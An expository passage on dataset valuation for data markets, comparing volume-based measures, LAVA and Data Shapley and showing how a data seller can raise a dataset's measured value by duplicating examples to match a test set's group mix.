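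Another approach is to value data without a test set. In 2021, Xinyi Xu and colleagues proposed using the *volume* of a dataset, a measure of how widely its examples are spread. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains that this approach treats copies as adding no diversity, and defines the volume as the determinant of the data's Gram matrix, XᵀX, where each row of X is one example. By that formula, however, copying examples increases the volume. For the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) the determinant is 1, and if each appears twice it is 4. A measure that resists copying therefore has to limit what repeated examples add. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes one such version, robust volume, as designed to resist replication.

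Volume doesn't depend on the test set, so a seller gains nothing by matching the test set's mix. Deleting examples can only lower the plain determinant. But volume also doesn't depend on the labels, so mislabelling every example leaves a dataset's value unchanged. When Jiang and colleagues compared eleven valuation methods, the volume-based one did no better than random numbers at any of their four tasks, which included finding mislabelled examples and choosing which examples to remove.

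*LAVA* (2023) keeps the labels and uses a validation set. It measures the distance between the training and validation data, roughly the smallest total movement that would turn one collection into the other. Repeating the whole training set five times doesn't change this distance because the proportions stay the same, but copying one valuable example many times increases it by distorting the proportions.

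But copying by group can reduce the distance. In Corrupted CIFAR, each training group makes up a quarter of the photographs, while the 1:3:3:1 test groups make up 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. To match the test set, an eighth of all the training photographs must move from one distortion to the other within each label. If the two distortions are one unit apart and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.25 before the edit and zero afterwards. LAVA would therefore reward the duplication that Chen and colleagues warn about, even though it is replication-robust in the usual sense of resisting indiscriminate copying.

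Shapley values can also be a poor guide for an honest curator. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing the highest-valued examples can be no better than choosing at random unless the measure of success meets certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that each example contributes a fixed amount and the score always rises with the total. Test accuracy does not meet this condition when the group mix matters, because another 0 on blue may help a dataset with few of them and hurt one with too many. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* tries to solve this problem by splitting the measure of success into simpler parts for which the values are more informative.

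A buyer who knows the mix they need can avoid paying for these edits by asking for the original data, along with the colour or distortion of each image, and applying the weights themselves. With the same weights and penalty, this replaces the seller's duplication, and the buyer keeps every photograph for later use. But the seller is unlikely to hand over the original if an edited version sells for more.
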